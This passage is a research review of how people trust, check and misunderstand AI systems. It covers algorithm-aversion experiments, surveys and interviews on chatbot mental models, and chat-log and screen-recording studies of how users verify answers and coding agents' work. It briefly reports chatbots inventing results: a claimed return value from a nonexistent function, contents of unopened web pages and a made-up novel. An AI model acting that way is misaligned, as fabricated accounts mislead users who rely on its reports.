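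Watching the model made people's beliefs about it more accurate. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model's forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had watched it guessed 28%. The bonuses imply a true figure of about 18%. But those who had watched only the model also overrated themselves, putting their own success rate at 33% when the average participant's was about 14%. Because their opinion of the model had become more accurate and their opinion of themselves had not, they now expected the model to do worse than they would.

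This explanation can't account for the people who saw both sets of results. On average they still thought the model was close more often than they were (37% of the time versus 32%), but they were among the least likely to choose it. In another study, among people who expected the model to be perfect more often than themselves, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

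Lee and See describe an expectation that automation will be perfect, which *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls the "perfect automation schema". This expectation may also contribute, and the airline studies offer some support. The model ranked six of the 50 states exactly right, but people who had not seen any of its forecasts expected 30, and those who had seen them still expected 15.

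Participants also rated the model as better than humans at weighing information consistently and worse at learning from mistakes. Someone who thinks a machine is consistent but learns poorly from mistakes would reasonably expect it to repeat its errors, which could make one error by a machine seem more serious than one by a person. These ratings were exploratory, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether they caused the aversion.

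### Why people may prefer a less consistent forecaster

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. In an example from *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, a Chicago Booth article about the research, a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feel further apart than forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

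Diminishing sensitivity to error can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose a person's annoyance equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes an annoyance of 2. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average annoyance of only 1.5. The person will choose the human forecaster for the chance of a perfect answer.

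By the same reasoning, even the best possible algorithm loses much of its appeal when outcomes are hard to predict, because it will seldom be almost exactly right. In the experiments, people became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the task became more unpredictable. When two methods were otherwise equal, people also preferred the one whose accuracy varied more. However, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in how many errors people would accept from algorithms. The survey asked about error rates, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied the size of errors in single forecasts.

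A preference for variance need not conflict with Lee and See's evidence that unpredictable faults damage trust more than constant ones, because an operator can work around a constant fault, whereas a person betting on a forecast can only hope for a good one. Chatbot users may be in either position. Variation helps someone who wants a striking slogan, since she can run the request ten times and keep the best result, but it doesn't help someone who needs the right amount of flour for a recipe unless she can tell which answer is correct.

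### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. They measured the weight that people put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight, then gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. They also moved further towards algorithmic advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive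 (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

The results differ partly because Logg and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or to have no clear preference. The aversion appeared among those who had watched it err.

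Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback and found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* notes that some apparent aversion to algorithms may be a general reluctance to take advice. But this can't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same drop when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

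According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers speak of algorithm aversion only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others include any general disapproval. When *In Praise of Computation* offered people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in diverse settings, they split about equally.

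People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people. By the researchers' standard, participants should have replaced their own guesses with the algorithm's answer, giving it a weight of 100%. On average, they gave it 34%. Experts relied on advice even less. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice about world events, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than those of online workers. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise, so the comparison doesn't prove that expertise was the cause.

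### Applying the results to generative AI

Feedback is the biggest difference between these experiments and everyday chatbot use. Marvin's users learned immediately whether it was right, yet one still needed about 45 rounds to work out a rule about small circles. Chatbot users may never find out that a summary omitted something important. Their requests also lack a short list of features, such as size and colour, that they could link to the errors. They will probably learn the error boundary more slowly, if at all.

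Scarce feedback could also affect a user's attitude toward the machine. Until she sees an error, she is in the position of Logg's participants and may be inclined to accept its output. One glaring mistake could then put her in the position of Dietvorst's participants, even though the error rate has not changed. This prediction is based on older machines, and experiments with chatbots would have to confirm it.

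The older experiments mostly had people accept or reject a whole output, or adjust a single number. A cook using a chatbot's recipe can keep most of it and correct one line. Being able to make that change may reduce her aversion to the chatbot, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, but it won't help her find the line that needs correcting. The results on error size are harder to apply to text, because the size of many mistakes, such as an invented quotation, can't be measured.

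Bansal's hardest condition may be the closest to current systems. The programming agents described earlier sometimes succeeded on one run and failed on the next, so a rule about which tasks they can do will sometimes be wrong, both about tasks it says they can do and about tasks it says they can't. The warning about updates also applies, since companies regularly replace the models behind their chatbots. But the exact figures from the game depend on its error rates and payments, and are of little use for estimating how often chatbot users will make mistakes.

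None of these experiments let people repeat a request to see whether the answer would change. Marvin's users could not ask it to judge an object again, and Dietvorst's formula would have returned the same forecast each time. The results therefore don't distinguish a belief in determinism from disappointment. However, when asked what an algorithm was, one of Logg's participants answered that it should "yield the same result for the same input exactly and consistently".

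## Interviews, surveys and quizzes: what lay and expert users believe

The participant who said that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input was talking about algorithms in general. A chatbot user may expect the same of a chatbot, or may never have thought about it. Researchers cannot tell which from the user's behaviour alone, so they ask people to explain, draw or predict what a system does.

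### How researchers find out what people believe

Sanchez and colleagues group the methods for studying mental models into four families. Researchers can ask questions in interviews or in surveys with open text boxes. They can let participants lead, by thinking aloud while using the system or by explaining it to the researcher as a teacher would. They can use rating scales and quizzes, including tests in which people predict the system's next output. Or they can have people make something, such as a drawing of the system or a set of cards sorted into groups. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of mental models.

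All of these methods can miss a belief about randomness. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the cook thinks her chatbot's answers vary by chance. She may never mention it in an interview, and an interviewer who raises the subject may give her the idea. When she thinks aloud about one recipe, she will have nothing to say about a second run unless she asks for one. A drawing of boxes and arrows can show where she thinks recipes come from, but it has no obvious place for chance. A quiz can include a direct question, but she may guess if she has never considered it.

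Even the answer to a direct question can be ambiguous. If the cook predicts that ten runs will all call for 500 g of flour, she may think the chatbot is deterministic, or she may think it is good at multiplication. Researchers could learn more by telling her that the chatbot has just wrongly answered 400 g and asking how likely it is to repeat the mistake. Someone who thought the chatbot was deterministic would say 100%, someone who saw the mistake as a passing glitch would say close to 0%, and someone who started from a uniform prior would say 67%.

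Researchers can also remove the variation in an AI's output before participants can notice it. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about how chatbots share data with connected services. Participants went through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both ChatGPT and Google Gemini, then drew the path of their data while thinking aloud. The researchers identified four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot. In one, the chatbot represented its parent company. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT, which found hotels through another company's extension, than of Gemini, which used Google's own. They also trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more.

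In this study's pilot sessions, people kept getting inconsistent responses, partly because they worded their requests differently. The researchers therefore gave later participants prompts that produced fairly consistent responses. They also stopped everyone just before the booking and showed them a screenshot of a successful one. These choices were reasonable for a study of data and privacy, but they removed the experience most likely to make people talk about randomness.

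Interviews are better at showing that a belief exists than at showing how common it is. If 10% of users hold a belief, a random sample of 20 users has a 12% chance of including no one who holds it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Interview samples are rarely random, so the risk of missing a belief could be higher.

### Looking up the answer

One common misconception is that a chatbot retrieves stored answers. In a survey of Americans by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database when asked a question, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If the answer were already written, that would suggest the same question should always get the same answer. But the survey doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans expect this, because a person could imagine a database and still expect the wording to change.

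Some people with technical training also think that AI looks up its answers in a database. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university in autumn 2025. They asked the students to give examples of hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), describe how they spotted them, and explain why they occur. Of the 52 who answered the last question, most blamed the way AI systems generate text, and over 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned prediction or probability. Others described a search, including one student who wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data" and answer from that.

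The database view also implies that errors should be common on obscure topics and rare on familiar ones, because a chatbot would invent an answer only when it couldn't find one. Twenty of the students' comments blamed the training data, and half of those mentioned gaps in it. Shoufan and Esmaeil reply that models also make factual errors about things their training data covers well. A cook who held the database view might check the recipe for a rare regional dish but not the one for a sponge cake, although the chatbot could get the cooking time wrong in either.

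The survey is an imperfect record of what students believe. The researchers counted comments, and one student could make several, so the percentages are not shares of students. Students answered online, under their own names, and could look things up. One said they had reached an explanation "upon doing some research". A student can copy a correct explanation of next-word prediction and still use the chatbot as if it were a search engine.

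### Why a wrong answer appears

Some of the engineering students explained hallucinations as bugs. One wrote that a chatbot is an algorithm and that "these codes may have some errors". But a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when all its code works as intended, because sampling will sometimes select a wrong token. Users will misjudge the risk if they wait for the company to fix the bug, or if they think the fault has passed because the next answer was right.

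For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after they had used ChatGPT 3.5 and experienced "nonsensical hallucinations", meaning unpredictable and meaningless replies to a request. Participants with a computer science background or experience with language models consistently saw these replies as errors, while novices saw them as the model acting on its own. The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from soothing and polite to either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

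Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *How students (really) use ChatGPT* that experienced users went back to thinking of ChatGPT as a machine and continued, while for novices the episode led to a more general fear of AI. The experienced users were closer to the truth, since a meaningless reply is not evidence that ChatGPT has a will. But calling the reply an error doesn't show whether they expected it to happen again. A user who continued might check the next answer more carefully or carry on as if nothing had happened. The results may also not apply to ordinary mistakes. A recipe with 400 g of flour instead of 500 g looks normal, so it is unlikely to unsettle anyone.

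Many people have heard of hallucinations but don't apply the idea to their own use. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 82% knew of hallucinations, 68% said they had encountered one, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss.

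Part of that loss probably came from the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to give it up. Ryser and colleagues argue that their results are representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. But they recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the percentages are a better description of this group than of the public.

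Some participants also confused how likely an error was with how much it would matter. One said they trusted the information 100% if it could acceptably be wrong, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. In the checking rule, p × L > c, a task's importance changes the loss L, not the error probability p. This participant would still check more when more is at stake, which is correct under the rule. The habit does harm later if low-stakes use builds up an untested impression that the chatbot is accurate.

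### Answers that vary and answers that agree

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, sets of ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, generated at temperature 1. Participants thought aloud and gave interviews afterwards. One said that so much overlap among the ten answers "makes me feel like it's pretty reliable". Another liked having ten outputs because they provided "a little bit more confirmation".

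A third participant interpreted variation between answers in two ways. They said they would trust the system less if ten answers about a rare topic often disagreed. But they took the variety in the answers about who invented the light bulb as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable", because it supplied more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". The two views are compatible if the first concerns answers that conflict and the second concerns answers that add to each other, as when one recipe includes a tip about greasing the tin and another leaves it out. The participant's mistake was to count the extra facts as knowledge without checking them.

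Swoopes and colleagues also suggest that people who see only one definitive-looking answer may assume that the model is highly certain and has a single correct answer to each question. They offer this hypothesis as a reason for interfaces to show more than one answer. Their interviews don't establish how many people make this assumption.

The chatbots that children design provide indirect evidence of how they view certainty. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots. The children wrote rules and used sliders to set traits on a scale from 1 to 3. The "confidence" slider changed how definite the chatbot sounded, but not its accuracy. Elementary and middle school students set it to 2.68 and 2.62 on average, while high school students chose 2.29. High school students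 gave more weight to transparency, which made the chatbot explain its limits. The researchers tentatively suggest that younger children may have taken sounding certain as a sign of trustworthiness. The age groups attended different workshops with different lessons, so age may not be the cause.

Middle and high school students could also adjust the chatbot's temperature. In interviews and worksheets, some said that a chatbot should not be too random, and that it earns trust by giving the same correct answer, with the same wording and details, each time it gets the same prompt. The researchers counted this theme as part of a broader category, response style, which also included confidence and formality, so the results don't show how many students raised it. Having a temperature control on the screen may have prompted some of them to raise it.

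Some children valued consistency in a chatbot even when its answers were wrong. Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle school students built were supposed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one that gave wrong answers, because both did what they were meant to do. These children knew that the answers were false, so they were using "trustworthy" in an unusual sense rather than misjudging the system. Someone else who noticed only that the chatbot was consistent could easily be misled.

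Repeating a question is a natural test for anyone who links consistency with truth. In the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil, 46% of the 96 usable comments on spotting hallucinations described verification. Of these, 70% involved outside sources or running the code. The other 30%, about 13 comments, involved going back to the same model to repeat the question or ask for sources, more detail or its level of confidence. One student took an answer that kept changing as a sign that the model was "guessing rather than recalling accurate knowledge".

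Like the cook's second request, this student's rule is only a partial check, because right answers can differ in wording and a model can repeat a mistake. Other students in the survey had seen a chatbot repeat a mistake. One described a chatbot that fell into a loop, eventually returning to a solution that hadn't worked. The first student also combines two mental models by treating a varying answer as a guess and a stable one as a memory, although the AI model generates both in the same way.

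### Trying to remove errors with better instructions

Several of the engineering students blamed hallucinations on unclear or incomplete prompts. They were partly right, because an ambiguous request can produce different answers, each correct for a different meaning of the request. But people can also credit an instruction for an improvement that had another cause.

A middle school student in Ozturk's workshops had a chatbot that was "hallucinating a lot", so the student added a rule telling it to double-check information, and reported that the rule "helped a lot". The students didn't know that the researchers had built errors into the platform so that children could learn to notice them. A separate model graded each chatbot's instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the platform rewrote the chatbot's replies to make them wrong until the grades improved.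 The new rule could have helped by raising the grades, without making the chatbot check anything. If so, the student learned something true about the workshop's software that might not hold for other chatbots.

Professionals who work with AI also rely heavily on instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with extensive AI experience, to describe a project lasting several months. Each wrote one description for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175.

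The content also differed. Participants gave colleagues a goal and left room for judgment, which the researchers compare to a compass. They gave the AI "railway tracks": detailed steps, output templates and, in half of the cases, a list of sources to use. In interviews, they described the AI as following instructions literally and missing their intent. They expected it to pick one direction when a request was unclear, and one participant worried that it would "steamroll right ahead". To prevent this, many told the AI to stop at certain points. One participant, who wanted a literature review, told it to wait for her to approve the search criteria before searching.

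Someone who sees an AI as a literal executor may think that any variation comes from gaps in the instructions. If she adds a sentence and the next run goes well, she would credit the sentence, as would someone who believes the AI is deterministic. A longer specification can rule out some wrong outcomes, but two runs from the same specification can still differ. Compulsory stops give a person the chance to catch a mistake whether it came from a vague instruction or from chance. Some participants thought AI work was so cheap that they planned to have several agents compete on the same project, which would give them more than one result to choose from.

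Petridis and colleagues recorded the instructions participants wrote but did not run them to see whether they helped. The researchers told participants to imagine a competent AI running on the newest models at the time (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5). Those models are now out of date, and some of the participants' habits may have come from even older ones.

### From beliefs to mistakes

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes how six false beliefs could lead to bad decisions. These are that models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only memorise their training data, that they remember everything or nothing about a user, that safety training is a removable filter, and that models either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin identifies some truth in each belief and the distinction it blurs.

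The "average of the internet" belief is the one most closely related to randomness. People who hold it confuse the distribution a model has learned, meaning its probabilities for every possible continuation, with one sample. Lin predicts that they will think bland text is inevitable, when a different prompt or temperature could change it. If the cook judges a chatbot by one recipe, she also treats a single sample as the whole distribution. If she thinks the chatbot remembers nothing, she might blame chance when it leaves out the eggs, even if the real cause was a stored remark about her allergy.

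Lin's paper is a conceptual argument, so the consequences it describes are predictions. The right-hand column of the table below also contains predictions, derived from the checking rule and the earlier arithmetic on repeated runs. The studies in the middle column did not measure how people's beliefs affected their decisions about right or wrong outputs.

| Belief | Evidence that people hold it | Predicted mistake |
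|---|---|---|
| The chatbot looks up its answer. | The Searchlight Institute found that 45% of Americans surveyed believed in a database and 21% in a script. Shoufan and Esmaeil found the database view among engineering students. | Overreliance after one right answer or on familiar topics; dismissal after one wrong answer. |
| The system is certain of its answer. | Weak. Swoopes and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis. Ozturk and colleagues found that younger children made their chatbots sound more confident. | Overreliance on answers that sound sure. |
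| A false answer is a glitch. | Some students in the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil blamed errors in the code. | Overreliance if the glitch seems to have passed; dismissal if the system seems broken. |
| Variation shows wide knowledge. | One participant told Swoopes and colleagues this. | Overreliance on extra facts that nobody has checked. |
| Unpredictable output shows a mind at work. | Rapp and colleagues found that novices saw nonsensical replies as autonomous behaviour. | Dismissal if the system seems hostile; overreliance if it seems thoughtful. |
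| Asking again verifies the answer. | Students described doing so to Shoufan and Esmaeil, and participants told Swoopes and colleagues that agreement suggested reliability. | Overreliance on consistent errors; dismissal of right answers whose wording changes. |
| Detailed instructions remove errors. | Partial. Petridis and colleagues found that professionals tried to prevent deviation this way, though they still planned to check the work. | Overreliance after a rewritten prompt happens to succeed. |

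Most of these beliefs can lead users to trust the AI too much or too little, depending on what they see first. Two cooks may both believe that the AI looks up recipes in a database. One receives a correct recipe and stops checking, while the other receives a wrong one, decides that the database lacks this recipe and gives up. Both would score the same on a questionnaire about their beliefs, although they are making opposite mistakes.

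There is little direct evidence of what users believe about randomness. Wang and colleagues asked about the flow of data, Shoufan and Esmaeil about false statements, Ryser and colleagues about trust, and Petridis and colleagues about delegation. Swoopes and colleagues showed people repeated answers to one question, but had only 19 participants, all from one university. None of these studies reports what share of the population expects a chatbot to repeat itself exactly, or what share thinks a repeated answer must be true. The Searchlight figures come closest, but they concern where answers come from.

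### Lay and expert users

Experience seems to change how people explain a failure. In the interviews by Rapp and colleagues, experienced users saw a failure as an error, while novices saw it as an autonomous act. But the experienced group included both people with a computer science background and people who had used language models a lot, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and practice. People who are comfortable with computers may also be more likely to seek out both.

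Users could also know that a model predicts words without knowing that its answers vary. Shoufan and Esmaeil recommend teaching students that language models work by "selecting the most probable next word" instead of retrieving facts. This corrects the database view but leaves out sampling. A model that always selected the most probable word would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from the rounding effects that occur at temperature zero. A student who learned only this description could explain why a chatbot invents a reference and still be surprised when it invents a different one in response to the same question.

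Lin argues that experts can hold folk theories too, because whether a theory is "folk" depends on the kind of explanation it offers, not on how sophisticated its holder is. A researcher can hold a technical account and an informal one at the same time. One of Lin's examples is the Association for Psychological Science's policy for authors, which warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats the model as a mere text generator. Lin thinks it would be better to ask which prompts, sampling settings and tools produced the content, and how someone checked it against primary sources.

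Specialists can also be wrong about randomness itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for example, assume that temperature zero guarantees a fixed response. One team's assumption doesn't show how common the belief is among experts. But a developer who holds it may test a prompt once at temperature zero, see a correct answer and conclude that the prompt will always work. A lay user who thinks of the AI as a database may skip a second check for much the same reason.

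## Chat logs and developers at work: how users check answers in practice

A survey can tell researchers that a developer expects the same answer every time at temperature zero, but they need a record of her work to see whether she skips a second test. The two main sources of such records are chat logs from people doing their own tasks and recordings of programmers' screens.

### Misconceptions in programming chats

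O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for mistaken beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to a chatbot running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and agreed to share what they typed. The chatbot could only read and write text. It could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers could recognise requests that assumed an ability it lacked.

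They started with 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code. Language models flagged those that might include a misconception, and the researchers checked the flagged ones by hand. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. Of these, 450 contained at least one request that fitted one of eight codes:

| Code | What the request assumes | Example | Conversations |
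|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The chatbot can open a link or read a live website. | Telling it to learn from a linked page | 221 |
| Algebra | It works like a calculator. | Asking for the value of an integral | 85 |
| Code execution | It can run a program. | Asking it to run some code and see if it works | 84 |
| Non-text output | It can produce pictures, sound or video. | Asking for a graph in the chat window | 62 |
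| Session memory | It remembers earlier conversations. | Asking it to repeat an instruction from an earlier chat | 8 |
| Local machine access | It can act on the user's computer. | Telling it to copy code to the clipboard | 7 |
| Continuous training | It knows the latest software versions. | Asking it to update code for the newest release | 6 |
| Clear session | A typed command resets the conversation. | Typing "clear" | 5 |

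The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations received more than one code. Language models had already picked out the suspicious conversations, so the counts don't mean that 60% of programmers hold a misconception. The 450 make up about 4% of the original set, though the screening probably missed some conversations with misconceptions. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers used a somewhat different list of misconceptions and found signs of a misconception in 50 of them.

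A prompt is only indirect evidence of what a user believes. Someone who asks a text-only chatbot to draw a horse may be testing it. A student may have pasted in a whole homework question without considering which parts the chatbot could do; the researchers suspected coursework in 79 of the 450 conversations. Someone who asks for the output of a short program may expect the chatbot to run it or to guess the output correctly, as it often can. The researchers dropped one coding category because they could not agree whether asking if a program "works" implies that the chatbot can run it. They report their counts as requests that presuppose an ability the chatbot lacks, and treat the belief behind each request as an inference.

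The researchers originally planned to look for surprise at randomness, but they never made it a code because they saw few conversations in which people repeated a prompt. This doesn't show that users understand randomness, since someone who never repeats a prompt has no chance to be surprised. Some people did resubmit prompts, but the researchers removed the 29 exact copies and 47 near copies they found among the flagged conversations because they wanted a variety of requests. Those conversations might have shown how people react to a second answer, although some of the near copies may have been attempts to improve the wording.

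One user did ask where a random number came from. In a chess-like game, the user told the chatbot to call a function that returns a random number from 1 to 8, and the chatbot reported that the function had returned 3. The user suspected the function didn't exist, and after several questions the chatbot replied that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". The user was right, but if the chatbot was sampling in the usual way, the 3 still came from a random draw. The draw used the model's next-token probabilities, which don't necessarily give the eight numbers equal chances.

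How long a misconception lasts may depend on whether the user can see the request fail. The chatbot explicitly declined in 63% of the conversations that asked for pictures or other non-text output, but in only 25% of those that assumed it had internet access. In some of the other internet-access conversations, it invented the contents of a page it had never opened. Of the users (identified by IP address) who made an internet-access request, 18% made one again in another conversation. None of the 62 users who asked for non-text output repeated that kind of request in another conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that visible failures correct the belief, but they also note that users whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the chatbot.

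A wrong amount of flour, like an invented web page, looks like a correct answer, while a missing picture is visibly a failure. Users may not comment on even a glaring error. In one conversation, the chatbot calculated the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and the user went on to the next problem.

### How often people question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of messages, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from a larger version of WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had made public. The ShareChat conversations ran until October 2025.

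A language model labelled users' replies as "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on. The researchers excluded pairs in which the chatbot had made no checkable claim or the user had not engaged with it. Checking and challenging, which they call scrutiny, together made up 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 replies.

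The researchers then looked at which features of an answer tended to precede scrutiny. The figures below compare the ratio of checks (or challenges) to acceptances with and without each feature, after adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation. A figure of 1 means no difference. A figure of 1.83 for refusals means that if users checked 20 times for every 100 acceptances when an answer contained no refusal, they checked about 37 times for every 100 when it did.

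| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all or part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These associations don't prove that the wording prompted the scrutiny, since a hard question can lead to a disclaimer in the answer and also make the user doubtful. The wording also did little to predict the user's reaction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictive model given the features of the answer scored 0.55, while one using the topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59.

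Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five usable exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny had it in more than 70% of their exchanges. This group included 14% of technical help conversations and 5% of writing conversations, possibly because faulty code often produces an error message and a faulty paragraph does not.

The 28.7% figure is based only on users' next messages, so it is not the share of answers that people check. If a cook reads a recipe, closes the chat and starts baking, her recipe is not in the data. If she compares the recipe with a cookbook and then asks about icing, her reply counts as accepting. The researchers also did not determine which answers were wrong, so a low rate of scrutiny could reflect overreliance or good answers. The labels are fairly reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of "checking"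 labels and 92% of "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how much scrutiny the language model missed.

Users' own reports can fill some of these gaps. *MonitrLLM* (2026) paired transcripts with ratings from the users in those conversations. Users reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts and in 12% of those without. But long conversations don't always fail. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and said that about 10% of the content was inaccurate.

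### Asking again and comparing answers

Neither collection of logs shows how often users send the same question again to see whether the answer changes, because Biswas and Lin had no category for it. "Are you sure?" comes closest, but it asks the chatbot to defend an answer already in the conversation, so the reply is not an independent second attempt.

Full chat histories suggest that people seldom type a request for another attempt. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 10,536 messages from a year of ChatGPT use by 36 undergraduates. The phrases "are you sure" and "try again" each appeared in six messages. Only seven students visibly questioned whether they could trust an answer. Students tested code by running it, but on other subjects they tended to judge whether an answer fitted what they already knew.

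Some students left without mentioning the error. One asked for recent young-adult novels, and ChatGPT invented a title with a synopsis and a publication date. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and ended the session. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the student had noticed that the book was made up or gone to look for it.

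The students examined what ChatGPT wrote but showed little interest in how it worked. None asked which version they were using, or whether it could browse the web or remember past conversations. However, counts of typed phrases miss anyone who regenerates an answer with a button or pastes the question into a new chat.

People may also compare answers from different companies' chatbots. In a survey reported in *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of users said they used two or more models concurrently, though they might not ask them the same question. If they do, each company's log will contain one ordinary question and no sign of a comparison. The true rate of reruns and comparisons is therefore unknown and could be well above what the logs suggest.

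### Checking the work of coding agents

Screen recordings capture some of the checks that logs leave out. For *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students with programming experience in two 20-minute sessions each. In one session, the students used GitHub Copilot Chat, a non-agentic assistant that proposes changes for the programmer to apply. In the other, they used Cursor's agent, which edits the files itself. They worked once on a project of their own and once on a legacy codebase, an existing speedgolf web application written by other people, to which they had to add a form for creating tournaments.

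The researchers divided each session into interaction cycles, which ran from one spell of prompt writing to the next, and noted what the student looked at in between:

| Share of cycles in which students | Non-agentic AI | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| read code, legacy codebase | 62% | 34% |
| read code, own project | 73% | 29% |
| viewed the running app, both projects | 47% | 83% |

In the most common cycle with the agent, students went straight from the prompt to the running app without reading the code or the agent's account of its changes.

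The 34% comes from six students and the 62% from five others, because each student used only one of the tools on the legacy codebase. But every student used both tools across two sessions, and comparing each student's sessions also showed significantly less code reading with the agent. Students using the non-agentic assistant had to open files to apply its suggestions, so some of their reading was probably part of editing rather than checking, which may explain part of the difference.

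The student can check the agent's work by using the app. If the save button does nothing, she will notice, however confident the agent sounds. But she sees only the cases she tries. Suppose the form mishandles 2% of tournaments, such as those that run past the end of a month. If she enters ten tournaments at random, she has an 82% chance of missing the fault (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Reading the code might reveal the faulty date rule straight away, if she understands the code.

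Variation between runs makes this harder, because an agent can write a different program for the same request. One run might produce a form that rejects an end date earlier than the start date, while another might leave that rule out. The two forms could look identical on the screen, and both would save a tournament with valid dates. If the student tests the first form and later asks the agent to rebuild it, her earlier tests don't cover the new version. She could assume that the date rule is still there if she believes the agent is deterministic.

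By reading the code of one version, she could see that it lacks the rule, but not what another run would have produced. Automated tests have the further advantage that she can easily repeat them on every new version, but they too cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

Programmers can also intervene while an agent is working. Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents, then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is consistent with the checking rule, since a mistaken deletion can cause a large loss.

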